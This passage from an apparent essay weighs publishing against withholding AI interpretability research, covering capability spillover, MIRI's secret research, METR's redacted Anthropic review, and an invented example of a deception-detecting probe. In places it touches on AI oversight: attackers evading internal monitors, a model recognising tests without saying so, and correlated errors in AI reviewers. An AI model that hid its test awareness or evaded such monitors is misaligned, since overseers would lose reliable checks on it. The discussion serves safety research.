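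Joseph and Poznansky also assume that a secret pilot is as accurate as an open one, which leaves out the main concern about closed research. Suppose the same share of ideas passed the pilot without outside review, but more of them were bad, so the average value of a passing idea fell from 16 to 13. The researcher would then expect 0.25 × (13 − 1.2) = 2.95, slightly less than the cost, and would drop the idea. If nobody noticed the pilots had become less reliable, the researcher would carry on and the manager would approve more bad ideas.

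In an extension of the model, only the researcher sees the pilot's results and can lie about them. The manager can rely on the report if the researcher cares little about the political and moral costs of the research but a lot about the harm a bad project would do once in use. Joseph and Poznansky call such people "unscrupulous patriots". To be completely honest, the researcher must care more about that harm than the manager does (five times as much when x = 0.2), because the researcher bears only a fraction x of the cost of using the idea. If the researcher cares slightly less than this, the manager still trusts the report, because the results that would tempt the researcher to lie are rare. When one occurs, the researcher makes up a better result, and the manager approves a project he would have rejected if he had known the real one.

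## How interpretability findings have been published and withheld

Interpretability is too young to be studied the way economists have studied secret patents. Its record consists of an argument among researchers, a few years of company releases, and one attempt to do related research in private.

### The argument over publishing

In 2023, alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, argued about whether to keep publishing interpretability work. They largely agreed that the decision should depend on how much a finding would help alignment compared with how much it would help make models more powerful, but they disagreed about which effect was larger.

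The case for publishing starts from the fact that far more people work on making AI more capable than on understanding it. A paper can draw academics into interpretability, where they can check and extend the work. It is unlikely to help capabilities research much, because thousands of people are already looking for ways to improve models, and interpretability researchers, who are studying something else, will seldom find one first.

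Opponents drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance, arguing that the larger and richer group would be quicker to use any finding that served both purposes. They also expected interpretability to become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for alignment, since engineers who understood a model well enough to detect deception in it could probably also improve it. They were therefore not reassured that interpretability had done so little for capabilities, because it had not done much for alignment either.

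A record of publishing without harm is weak evidence of safety for another reason. Suppose one finding in a hundred would speed up AI development by months and the rest would have no effect. A field that published 50 findings would have a 61% chance of having done no harm (0.99^50), so its members could easily conclude that publishing was safe. A few decisions about what to publish may therefore matter far more than all the others.

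One proposal was that researchers publish most findings widely but first show any with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people. A stricter proposal would keep private any research that could significantly advance capabilities, sharing it only with people at several organisations who had promised not to use it for that purpose. Its supporters granted that secrecy slows research. They also thought that interpretability was not yet close to such insights and needed to grow, and that keeping ordinary capabilities research private was more urgent. So they were mainly recommending that interpretability become private later, before it produced such insights. That requires someone to recognise the right moment in time, since published findings cannot be withdrawn.

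Some of the replies questioned what form success in interpretability would take. A small private group might find it if it were a single theoretical insight, but software for looking inside models would improve as other software does, through thousands of users who report faults and add features. A private group would lose most of that help. The short history of the Jacobian lens fits the software case better, since its corrected version included an improvement from a public forum.

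Others replied that research too dangerous to publish is usually not worth doing, because secrets leak and rivals copy them. They would rather study questions whose answers are safer to publish, such as what a model's values are instead of why its architecture works. This would avoid many of the hard decisions about publication, but only if researchers can tell in advance which questions have safe answers.

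### H3

Almost all of this was guesswork. The standard example of an actual capability spillover is H3, a language-model architecture from December 2022.

Most language models use attention, which compares every word in a text with every other, so the computation grows as n², where n is the text's length. H3 instead uses state space models, which keep a running summary of the text, and their computation grows as n log n. If a text grows from 1,000 words to 100,000, attention needs 10,000 times as much computation and a state space model needs about 167 times as much.

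State space models before H3 had been poor at language. H3's developers credited Anthropic's research on induction heads, which are parts of a model that continue a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later has "Ada" again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. The developers turned this ability into a test, found that existing state space models did badly on it, and designed H3 to do well. Hyena, a later architecture, built on H3 and drew on the same research.

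Nobody disputes that interpretability inspired H3, but people disagree about whether that made AI more powerful. Sceptics pointed out in 2023 that no leading model used H3, and that most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping once the networks get larger. But a few such changes, including attention itself, have lasted and had very large effects, so a low success rate does not make the risk of making AI more powerful negligible.

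H3 has had more influence since then. Mamba, an architecture published in December 2023, bases its main building block partly on H3's, and in 2024 the company AI21 released a language model that combines Mamba with attention. This weakens the sceptics' argument, but it doesn't show that the spillover was large. Interpretability seems to have supplied a good diagnosis, that state space models were bad at recalling earlier words, but not the design. Other researchers had been improving these models for years, and somebody would probably have noticed the weakness before long.

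The lack of better examples than H3 is also hard to interpret, because a company that used an interpretability finding to improve its own model would have a commercial reason to keep quiet about it. Academics wrote the H3 paper, and they had good reason to say where their ideas came from.

### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, tried withholding its research, though that research was not on interpretability. It was looking for new theoretical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the methods used to train neural networks. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them.

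Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave two main reasons. One was that nobody could predict what the research would lead to. He said the findings might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower limit for every result. It helps engineers control errors but doesn't speed up ordinary calculation, and Soares thought MIRI should publish findings like that as widely as possible. But the findings might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning even though a programmer can build a network that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. He thought it could take five or ten years to find out what an insight led to.

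His other reason was psychological. Researchers at MIRI, including Soares, reported that they shied away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet considered. They felt they could think more freely at retreats where everybody knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. In Joseph and Poznansky's model of intelligence agencies, secrecy similarly lets people pursue ideas they would otherwise drop. However, MIRI's only evidence was its researchers' self-reports, and feeling freer does not necessarily lead to better ideas.

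Unusually, MIRI also listed in advance the problems it expected secrecy to cause: more trouble attracting and judging new researchers, less outside feedback, and more difficulty for donors in seeing whether the work deserved support. It expected these problems to be substantial but predicted "a significant net speed-up" to its research overall. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the experiment because it would generate data on the consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

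The speed-up did not appear. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, was hopeful enough about the project to keep it as their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly. Some staff left. By its next strategy update, MIRI had shifted its focus to policy and communications, though it continued some research.

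Soares did not blame secrecy for the failure. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The research had begun in 2017, the year before MIRI announced the policy, and the project's goal was so ambitious that it was likely to fail anyway. MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals that others had published.

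Loss of funding was one of the predicted harms of secrecy, but secrecy evidently did not cut off MIRI's funding, though it may have put off potential donors. MIRI received more than $6 million in 2020, most from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and spent slightly more than $7.4 million.

MIRI continued to publish some work under the policy, including Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. These projects allow only a limited comparison between open and withheld research at the same institution, because they dealt with different problems and MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of the rest.

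The experiment produced much less data than Clark had hoped. Outsiders know that the project failed, which is more than they know about most failures in secret government research. But because MIRI kept most of the results private, outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right. If the theory was wrong, an outside mathematician might have spotted the mistake in 2018. Anyone who now has the same idea may have to rediscover its faults.

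### What companies release

Another alignment company, Conjecture, adopted a policy of marking every internal project as secret, private or public. It assumed that alignment research would sometimes reveal ways to make AI more capable, and wanted rules in place before that happened.

The large AI companies have published a good deal of interpretability research. Besides the papers on Claude, Anthropic released software in 2025 for tracing the steps by which open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reach their answers. That December, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of pretrained tools that split the activity of its open-weight Gemma 3 models into features. OpenAI published research in 2025 on small models in which nearly all the connections are set to zero, which makes the remaining ones easier to follow.

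These releases show that the companies had not closed the field, but nobody outside the companies knows what share of their findings they have withheld. There is no public list of rejected or delayed papers. The published work includes some unflattering results, such as Anthropic's finding that Claude often recognised tests without saying so. A company could publish such results and still withhold anything that helped it train a better model.

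A published finding can still be hard to check if the model is closed. For example, researchers changed the rhyme Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned, but repeating that experiment requires access to the model's internals, so only Anthropic, or someone it gives access, can do it. Outsiders can check the reasoning and use Anthropic's software to test the method on other models, such as Gemma, but they have to trust the reported measurements.

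Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who reviewed Anthropic's draft on a "global workspace", could point out that a test was missing, but they needed Anthropic to supply the analysis. Publication allowed more people to notice flaws in the argument, but it hardly changed how many could notice flaws in the data.

Researchers can avoid this problem by studying open-weight models. However, a feature found in Gemma may not exist in a much larger closed model, and closed models are often the ones whose behaviour people most need to understand.

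### METR's redacted evidence

Companies can also let a few outsiders see private material. In 2026, Anthropic gave this kind of access to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, so that it could examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This is an example of how a company can handle evidence it considers too useful to its rivals to publish, although the subject was not interpretability.

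Anthropic gave METR internal data and documents. In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research.

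METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

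The missing evidence matters more because it was ambiguous. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers could reasonably have trusted METR to report a single clear measurement accurately, but since competent people could interpret this evidence differently, having a second group examine it would have been very useful.

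METR's access to a private version of a report from August was still useful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who had read only the public version would have had less reason to raise this possibility.

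Such arrangements don't always lead to heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents acting without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the four companies removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The difference may lie in the subject, since a description of how a company speeds up its research is close to instructions for doing the same.

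In late November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He granted there was a case for not publishing the material but saw no reason a committee could not read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

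Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Outsiders can't settle this, because a company that thinks faster AI development is dangerous has a reason to keep an efficient method from other companies, and so does one that wants to stay ahead of them. Capability spillover would likewise give a company a respectable reason to withhold an interpretability finding that made models cheaper to train, whether or not it was the real reason.

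Byrne's distinction between publication and confidential disclosure resembles the British and American governments' use of cleared outsiders. The public also had to trust the five cryptographers who examined Skipjack, but after five years the NSA declassified the cipher and anyone could check it. White gave no date by which readers could check METR in the same way.

### Errors that publication left in place

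Publishing everything would not make interpretability reliable. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives an example of open, peer-reviewed research that left readers unable to tell which of two explanations to believe.

In one example, researchers trained small networks to combine mathematical operations, such as two ways of reordering a set of objects. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how the networks did this. A year later Stander and colleagues proposed a different mechanism. Both explanations looked credible, but they contradicted each other. In 2025 Wu and colleagues brought them into a single framework and showed that both were partly right. Nobody could compare the earlier results directly because the two teams had used different methods.

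Settling this disagreement took about two years, even though the networks were tiny by modern standards, the task had a known right answer, and anyone could train a copy of them. A disagreement about a large commercial model would be much harder to settle.

One source of such conflicts is the way researchers decide which parts of a model matter. A common method, activation patching, uses two prompts. Suppose the clean prompt asks for the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the corrupted prompt asks about some other landmark. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, but replaces the activity of one component with its activity from the clean prompt. If the model moves back towards "Paris", the component probably helps to produce that answer. The component's score is

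Δ = F(patched run) − F(corrupted run)

where F is some measure of how strongly the model favours the right answer. The trouble is that there are several reasonable choices of F. A model gives every possible next word a number, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. In this invented example, the researcher patches two components, A and B, one at a time:

| Run | Logit for Paris | Logit for Rome | Logit for London | Paris minus Rome | Probability of Paris |
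|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 6% |
| A patched | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 12% |
| B patched | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 58% |

If F is the difference between the logits for Paris and Rome, A scores 4 and B scores 3, so A looks more important. If F is the probability of Paris, A adds about 5 percentage points and B adds about 51. Both calculations are correct. They rank the components differently because A only makes Rome less likely, while B makes Paris more likely than any other city. A paper could therefore name either A or B as the key component, depending on which measure it reported.

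The choice of corrupted prompt can also change the result, because an unusual prompt may push the model into a state it would never reach in normal use. A high score doesn't prove that every component in a proposed mechanism is necessary. To test that, researchers have to remove the components one at a time and see whether the explanation gets worse. Lan and colleagues list other common failures, such as showing only favourable examples or not trying the method on a network with random parameters. If the method finds a convincing explanation there too, the explanation is probably an illusion.

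Most of these problems were already well known, but researchers often discuss them in forum posts, social media threads and private messages, where other readers may never find them. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform that would collect criticisms, failed replications and partial results next to the claims they concern, and record which claims depend on which. A reader who learned that an experiment was wrong could see which other claims relied on it. Such a record might have helped with the car-detector circuit, which much of the field misread for years if Cammarata is right.

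The platform does not exist yet, and its designers admit that it would be less useful if people did not actively take part. Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, and a new website would not change that.

A closed laboratory could set up something similar for its own staff, perhaps more easily, since managers can require people to write down failed replications. Lan and colleagues say that studies by leading experts benefit from rigorous internal checking, which the wider field cannot count on. But their main example depended on a second team being free to study a question that someone else had apparently answered. A company that wanted to avoid duplicated work would probably have given the problem to one team, and would then have had a credible but only half-right explanation with nothing to contradict it.

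## Where the comparison with interpretability holds and where it fails

A forged signature proves that the signature scheme is broken, and anyone can check the forgery in seconds. An explanation of a neural network is much harder to refute, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. A wrong explanation can therefore go uncorrected for longer, so secrecy does more harm to interpretability than to cryptography.

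### Testing an explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search completely. They ran every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. That gives more than 45,000 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible with one another.

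Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, although no network tested had only one explanation. Because large models also do many things, they may be less ambiguous than these results suggest.

Several popular interpretability methods also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses this problem and takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant brain activity. They had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. Like Lan and colleagues, the paper recommends also testing each method on a randomised network.

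Livermore's physicists skipped a similar check when they didn't measure the signal from their reflectors separately. In this respect, interpretability is more like the X-ray laser programme than like cryptography, because researchers can mistake an effect of their instruments for a discovery.

A closed laboratory can run many checks itself. Sharkey and colleagues suggest building a small network by hand, so the right explanation is known, and testing whether a method recovers it. They also suggest testing an explanation by using it to predict how a model will fail, or to do a practical task better than other methods can.

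These checks are least helpful for claims that something is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no deception circuit. The claim that a cipher has no fast attack also rests on a failed search, but a working attack refutes it at once. Someone who found a suspicious circuit would still have to show that the model uses it to deceive.

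### Access to the models

A cryptographer can attack a published cipher with pen and paper because the publication contains the whole cipher, whereas a published finding about a closed model leaves out the model. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to test Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks rhymes in advance. Both Claude and the tool Anthropic used to split the model's activity into features are proprietary, so Jacopin used four much smaller open models and publicly available tools. Anthropic's paper also doesn't report how strongly the researchers suppressed and boosted the features. Jacopin tried eight strengths, and the best one ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the set-up.

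As in Claude, changing the features worked at only one position in the text, but in the open models this position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme, instead of at the line break. When Jacopin changed the features at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the new word nearly always became the first word of the line, and the rhyme stayed the same.

Jacopin does not call this a refutation, since small models may not plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) support that explanation in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, where they found that larger models in the open Qwen-3 family planned better on simple tasks, although even the large ones seldom planned rhymes far ahead. (Ameisen works at Anthropic.) So Claude may plan because it is larger, or Anthropic may have misread its results, and outsiders cannot tell which without access to Claude.

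Publishing a finding about a closed model therefore leads to less error correction than publishing a cipher, so withholding the finding does less harm than withholding a cipher. A company does more harm by withholding a general method than by withholding a finding about a closed model, because outsiders could have tested the method on open models.

Open models also limit how long a secret stays useful. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the earlier scores of closed ones, and found that the best open model was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months. If a finding holds for most models of a certain ability, outsiders may be able to discover it themselves a few months later. However, they can't use an open model to confirm what a company says about its own model.

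One difference favours secrecy. A cipher that follows Kerckhoffs's principle can be public because its key is secret, but a monitor that watches a model's internal activity has no such key. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who learn which features the monitor relies on may be able to write prompts that don't activate them. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue in computer security for a system that becomes less useful merely because people know how it works. Even so, Barez and colleagues advise developers to test their safeguards against attackers who know everything about those safeguards, which is close to what Kerckhoffs recommended.

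### Staff and motives

Secrecy does the least harm when most of the people who could spot a flaw work inside the secret program, as they did in the Manhattan Project. Interpretability researchers are more scattered. The review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, of whom three were at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. The review by Barez and colleagues has 27, and only one lists a large AI company as an affiliation. These counts probably understate the companies' share, since academics have more reason to write reviews. But a company that employs only a tenth of the people able to find a subtle flaw is much less likely to find it than the whole field.

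AI researchers can change employers more freely than weapons scientists could. A weapons designer who left Los Alamos could go to Livermore but not to a foreign laboratory, whereas an AI researcher can join a direct competitor and will still know what worked, regardless of any contract. Company secrecy is therefore both less harmful and less useful than government secrecy.

Companies also profit from secrecy, which intelligence agencies mostly did not. GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret and so missed a chance to make money from it, whereas a company that hides a cheaper way to train models can undercut its competitors. The company therefore has a reason to keep the secret after any danger has passed. It also has a reason to publish results that make its models look safe, so the public record may be biased even if every published result is correct.

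The temptation to accept a reassuring result is greatest when a company uses interpretability to judge its own product. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But the deception may depend on features with harmless descriptions. A company about to release the model has little reason to keep looking, much as Maertens had little reason to find that the German navy's Enigma was insecure. Los Alamos and Livermore reviewed each other's work, but competing AI companies don't normally open their models to one another.

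### How soon the findings are needed

The Tolman Committee worried about harm perhaps twenty years away, whereas Anthropic's interpretability team favours work that will affect safety within 18 months. If the next few years matter most, the slow loss of talent is a weaker objection to secrecy than it was in 1945.

Errors are a more urgent problem, because a company may rely on a finding as soon as its researchers make it. Publication helps only if outsiders find the errors quickly enough. Suppose that each month outsiders find a constant share of the remaining errors of a certain kind. If they find half within three months, about as long as it took to correct the Jacobian lens, they would find 98% within 18 months. If finding half takes two years, as long as it took to reconcile the competing explanations of tiny networks, they would find only 41% within 18 months. A short deadline therefore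 strengthens the case for publishing when outsiders can find the errors quickly. When they can't, publication may come too late, and a company would do better to give a few well-chosen people full access before it relies on the finding.

### AI agents as reviewers

A closed laboratory can now use AI agents as additional reviewers without letting anyone in. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reads interpretability research, runs its code and tries to reproduce the results. They tested it on 30 pieces of research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers found, and 51 others they missed. The human reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each piece, so a larger human team might have missed fewer. The agent was still clearly useful, but it needed to run the code.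 When it did, it agreed with the human reviewers more than 80% of the time, compared with only about 45% when it didn't.

The drawback is that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that they always failed together. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

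n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation. With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, the three models provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Even with a thousand reviewers this correlated, a company would have less evidence about their average error rate than two independent judges would provide, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.8.

The problem may get worse as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

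None of these three studies tested interpretability, where it is difficult even to measure how good an AI reviewer is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a system whose explanations looked about as good as those of human researchers on six published problems, but closer examination showed that the agreement hid deeper problems with the evaluation. Matching the human explanation is weak evidence that the system's explanation is correct if thousands of other explanations also fit.

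Mixing different kinds of model gives more independent judgments. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Even copies of one model don't always make the same mistake. In the attack on HAWK, one copy of Claude rejected the key idea and another made it work. AI agents therefore make secrecy less harmful when a careful reader could catch the errors by running the code, but they are a poor substitute for outsiders when a whole team and its models share an assumption.

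### Between secrecy and publication

Something like each of the main compromises between secrecy and publication has a precedent.

One compromise, favoured by some alignment researchers in 2023, is a trusted network whose members would promise not to use shared findings to make AI more powerful. The nearest precedent is the physicists' voluntary silence about fission, which failed in 1939 but kept Fermi's graphite figure from Germany a year later. Those physicists shared an enemy, whereas a network might include rival companies, and none of them could easily tell whether another had used a finding in training. A network of academics and nonprofit researchers would have less of this problem but also less access to the best models.

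Delayed release resembles the American secrecy orders of the Second World War, which seem to have slowed follow-on work without suppressing ideas for good. The main risk is that a delay becomes permanent, as has happened with many government records that can't be released until somebody finds time to review them. A company should fix the release date in advance. With open models three or four months behind, a delay of several years would probably protect little, and outsiders couldn't correct any error in the finding during that time.

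Advance notice to those affected has the best record, and that record comes from computer security. Hall and colleagues recount that companies often used to threaten researchers who reported flaws, but many now invite and pay for such reports. HAWK's designers, for instance, had weeks of notice before Anthropic published its attack on the scheme.

It is less clear whom to warn about an AI model. Hall and colleagues ask whether someone who finds that a model has memorised private data should tell the company, the owner of the data or the people it describes. The delay before a public repair reaches users' computers has also become more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which an open model turned public Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users into working attacks. The larger problem is that a warning helps only if the recipient can repair something.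 A company can fix a monitor that attackers know how to evade, but there is nothing to repair when the finding is a cheaper way to train models, so waiting doesn't make it safe to publish.

A laboratory could also publish its methods and negative results but withhold details that would help others build more powerful models. DES, a precedent for this, protected its users, but other designers could learn little from it without IBM's reasons for the design. GCHQ's paper on Soliloquy is the closest precedent for publishing a negative result. It alerted outsiders to the same weakness in their own designs, but they also reconstructed much of the attack from the few details it gave. Competent readers may similarly work out a training method from a paper that only hints at it.

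Finally, a company can show everything to outside reviewers who agree to keep it confidential. Cleared outsiders did well with Skipjack and with Sandia's safety signal, but they often had little time and saw only what the agency showed them. METR's agreement with Anthropic improved on this by letting METR tell readers when missing evidence mattered. Reviewers of interpretability work would also need to run experiments on the model. An AI reviewer did much worse when it could not run the code, and people who see only a written report are at a similar disadvantage.

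### An invented finding

Suppose a company makes a finding that is useful for both safety and training. This example and its numbers are invented.

Its researchers build a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect deception. They give the model 1,000 prompts that ask for honest answers and 1,000 that ask it to play a liar, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. The probe correctly classifies 98% of new prompts of the same kind. One signal it uses shows whether the model already knows the answer to a question. The researchers realise that this signal also shows which training examples the model has already learned, and that skipping those would make training 30% cheaper.

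The probe has a flaw that nobody at the company suspects. Sharkey and colleagues explain that probes can detect activity that accompanies a concept but plays no role in how the model uses it. This probe partly detects role-play, so it catches 95% of lies when the model is playing a liar but only 20% of the lies the model tells unprompted. If the model tells 100 unprompted lies in a million answers, the company expects the probe to miss 5, but it misses 80. Testing the probe on a randomised network would not expose the flaw, because that network has learned neither role-play nor deception.

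The company will rely on the probe for the next 18 months. Twenty of its employees and 180 people elsewhere could find the flaw, each with a 2% chance in that time. A trusted network would add 40 of those outsiders to the 20 employees. Five confidential reviewers who write their own prompts would each have a 10% chance. If the company publishes only the probe, the 180 outsiders have to test it on open models, so each has a 1% chance. If it publishes everything after six months, each outsider has two-thirds of the original 2% chance.

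| Choice | Chance that somebody finds the flaw | Expected share of the 18 months in which rivals have the training method |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything secret | 33% | 20% |
| Confidential reviewers | 61% | 25% |
| Trusted network | 70% | 50% |
| Publish the probe only | 89% | 60% |
| Publish everything after six months | 94% | 73% |
| Publish everything now | 98% | 100% |

Let B be the benefit of finding the flaw, and H the harm if rivals had the training method for the whole 18 months. The value of each choice is B times the first percentage minus H times the second. Publishing everything now is best if H is less than about 15% of B, and waiting six months is best from there to just under 40%. Publishing only the probe is best up to about 80%. Above that, using confidential reviewers is best until H reaches five times B, and full secrecy is best beyond that point. The trusted network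 is never the best choice, because it leaks the method too often for the number of reviewers it adds.

The result depends heavily on two of the guesses. If the reviewers were no better than the company's own staff, they would not be worth the risk of a leak. Publishing only the probe would then be best until H reached about 1.4 times B, and full secrecy would be best after that. A reviewer's independence and background therefore matter a great deal. If any competent reader could work out the training method from the probe, publishing the probe alone would be worse than publishing everything.

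The company is also the wrong judge of H, because it would profit from keeping the method secret even if the method's spread harmed no one else. It could ask the confidential reviewers to estimate H as well. If the reviewers found the flaw, the company could warn others that use similar probes, give them time to retrain, and then publish the flaw without mentioning the training method.
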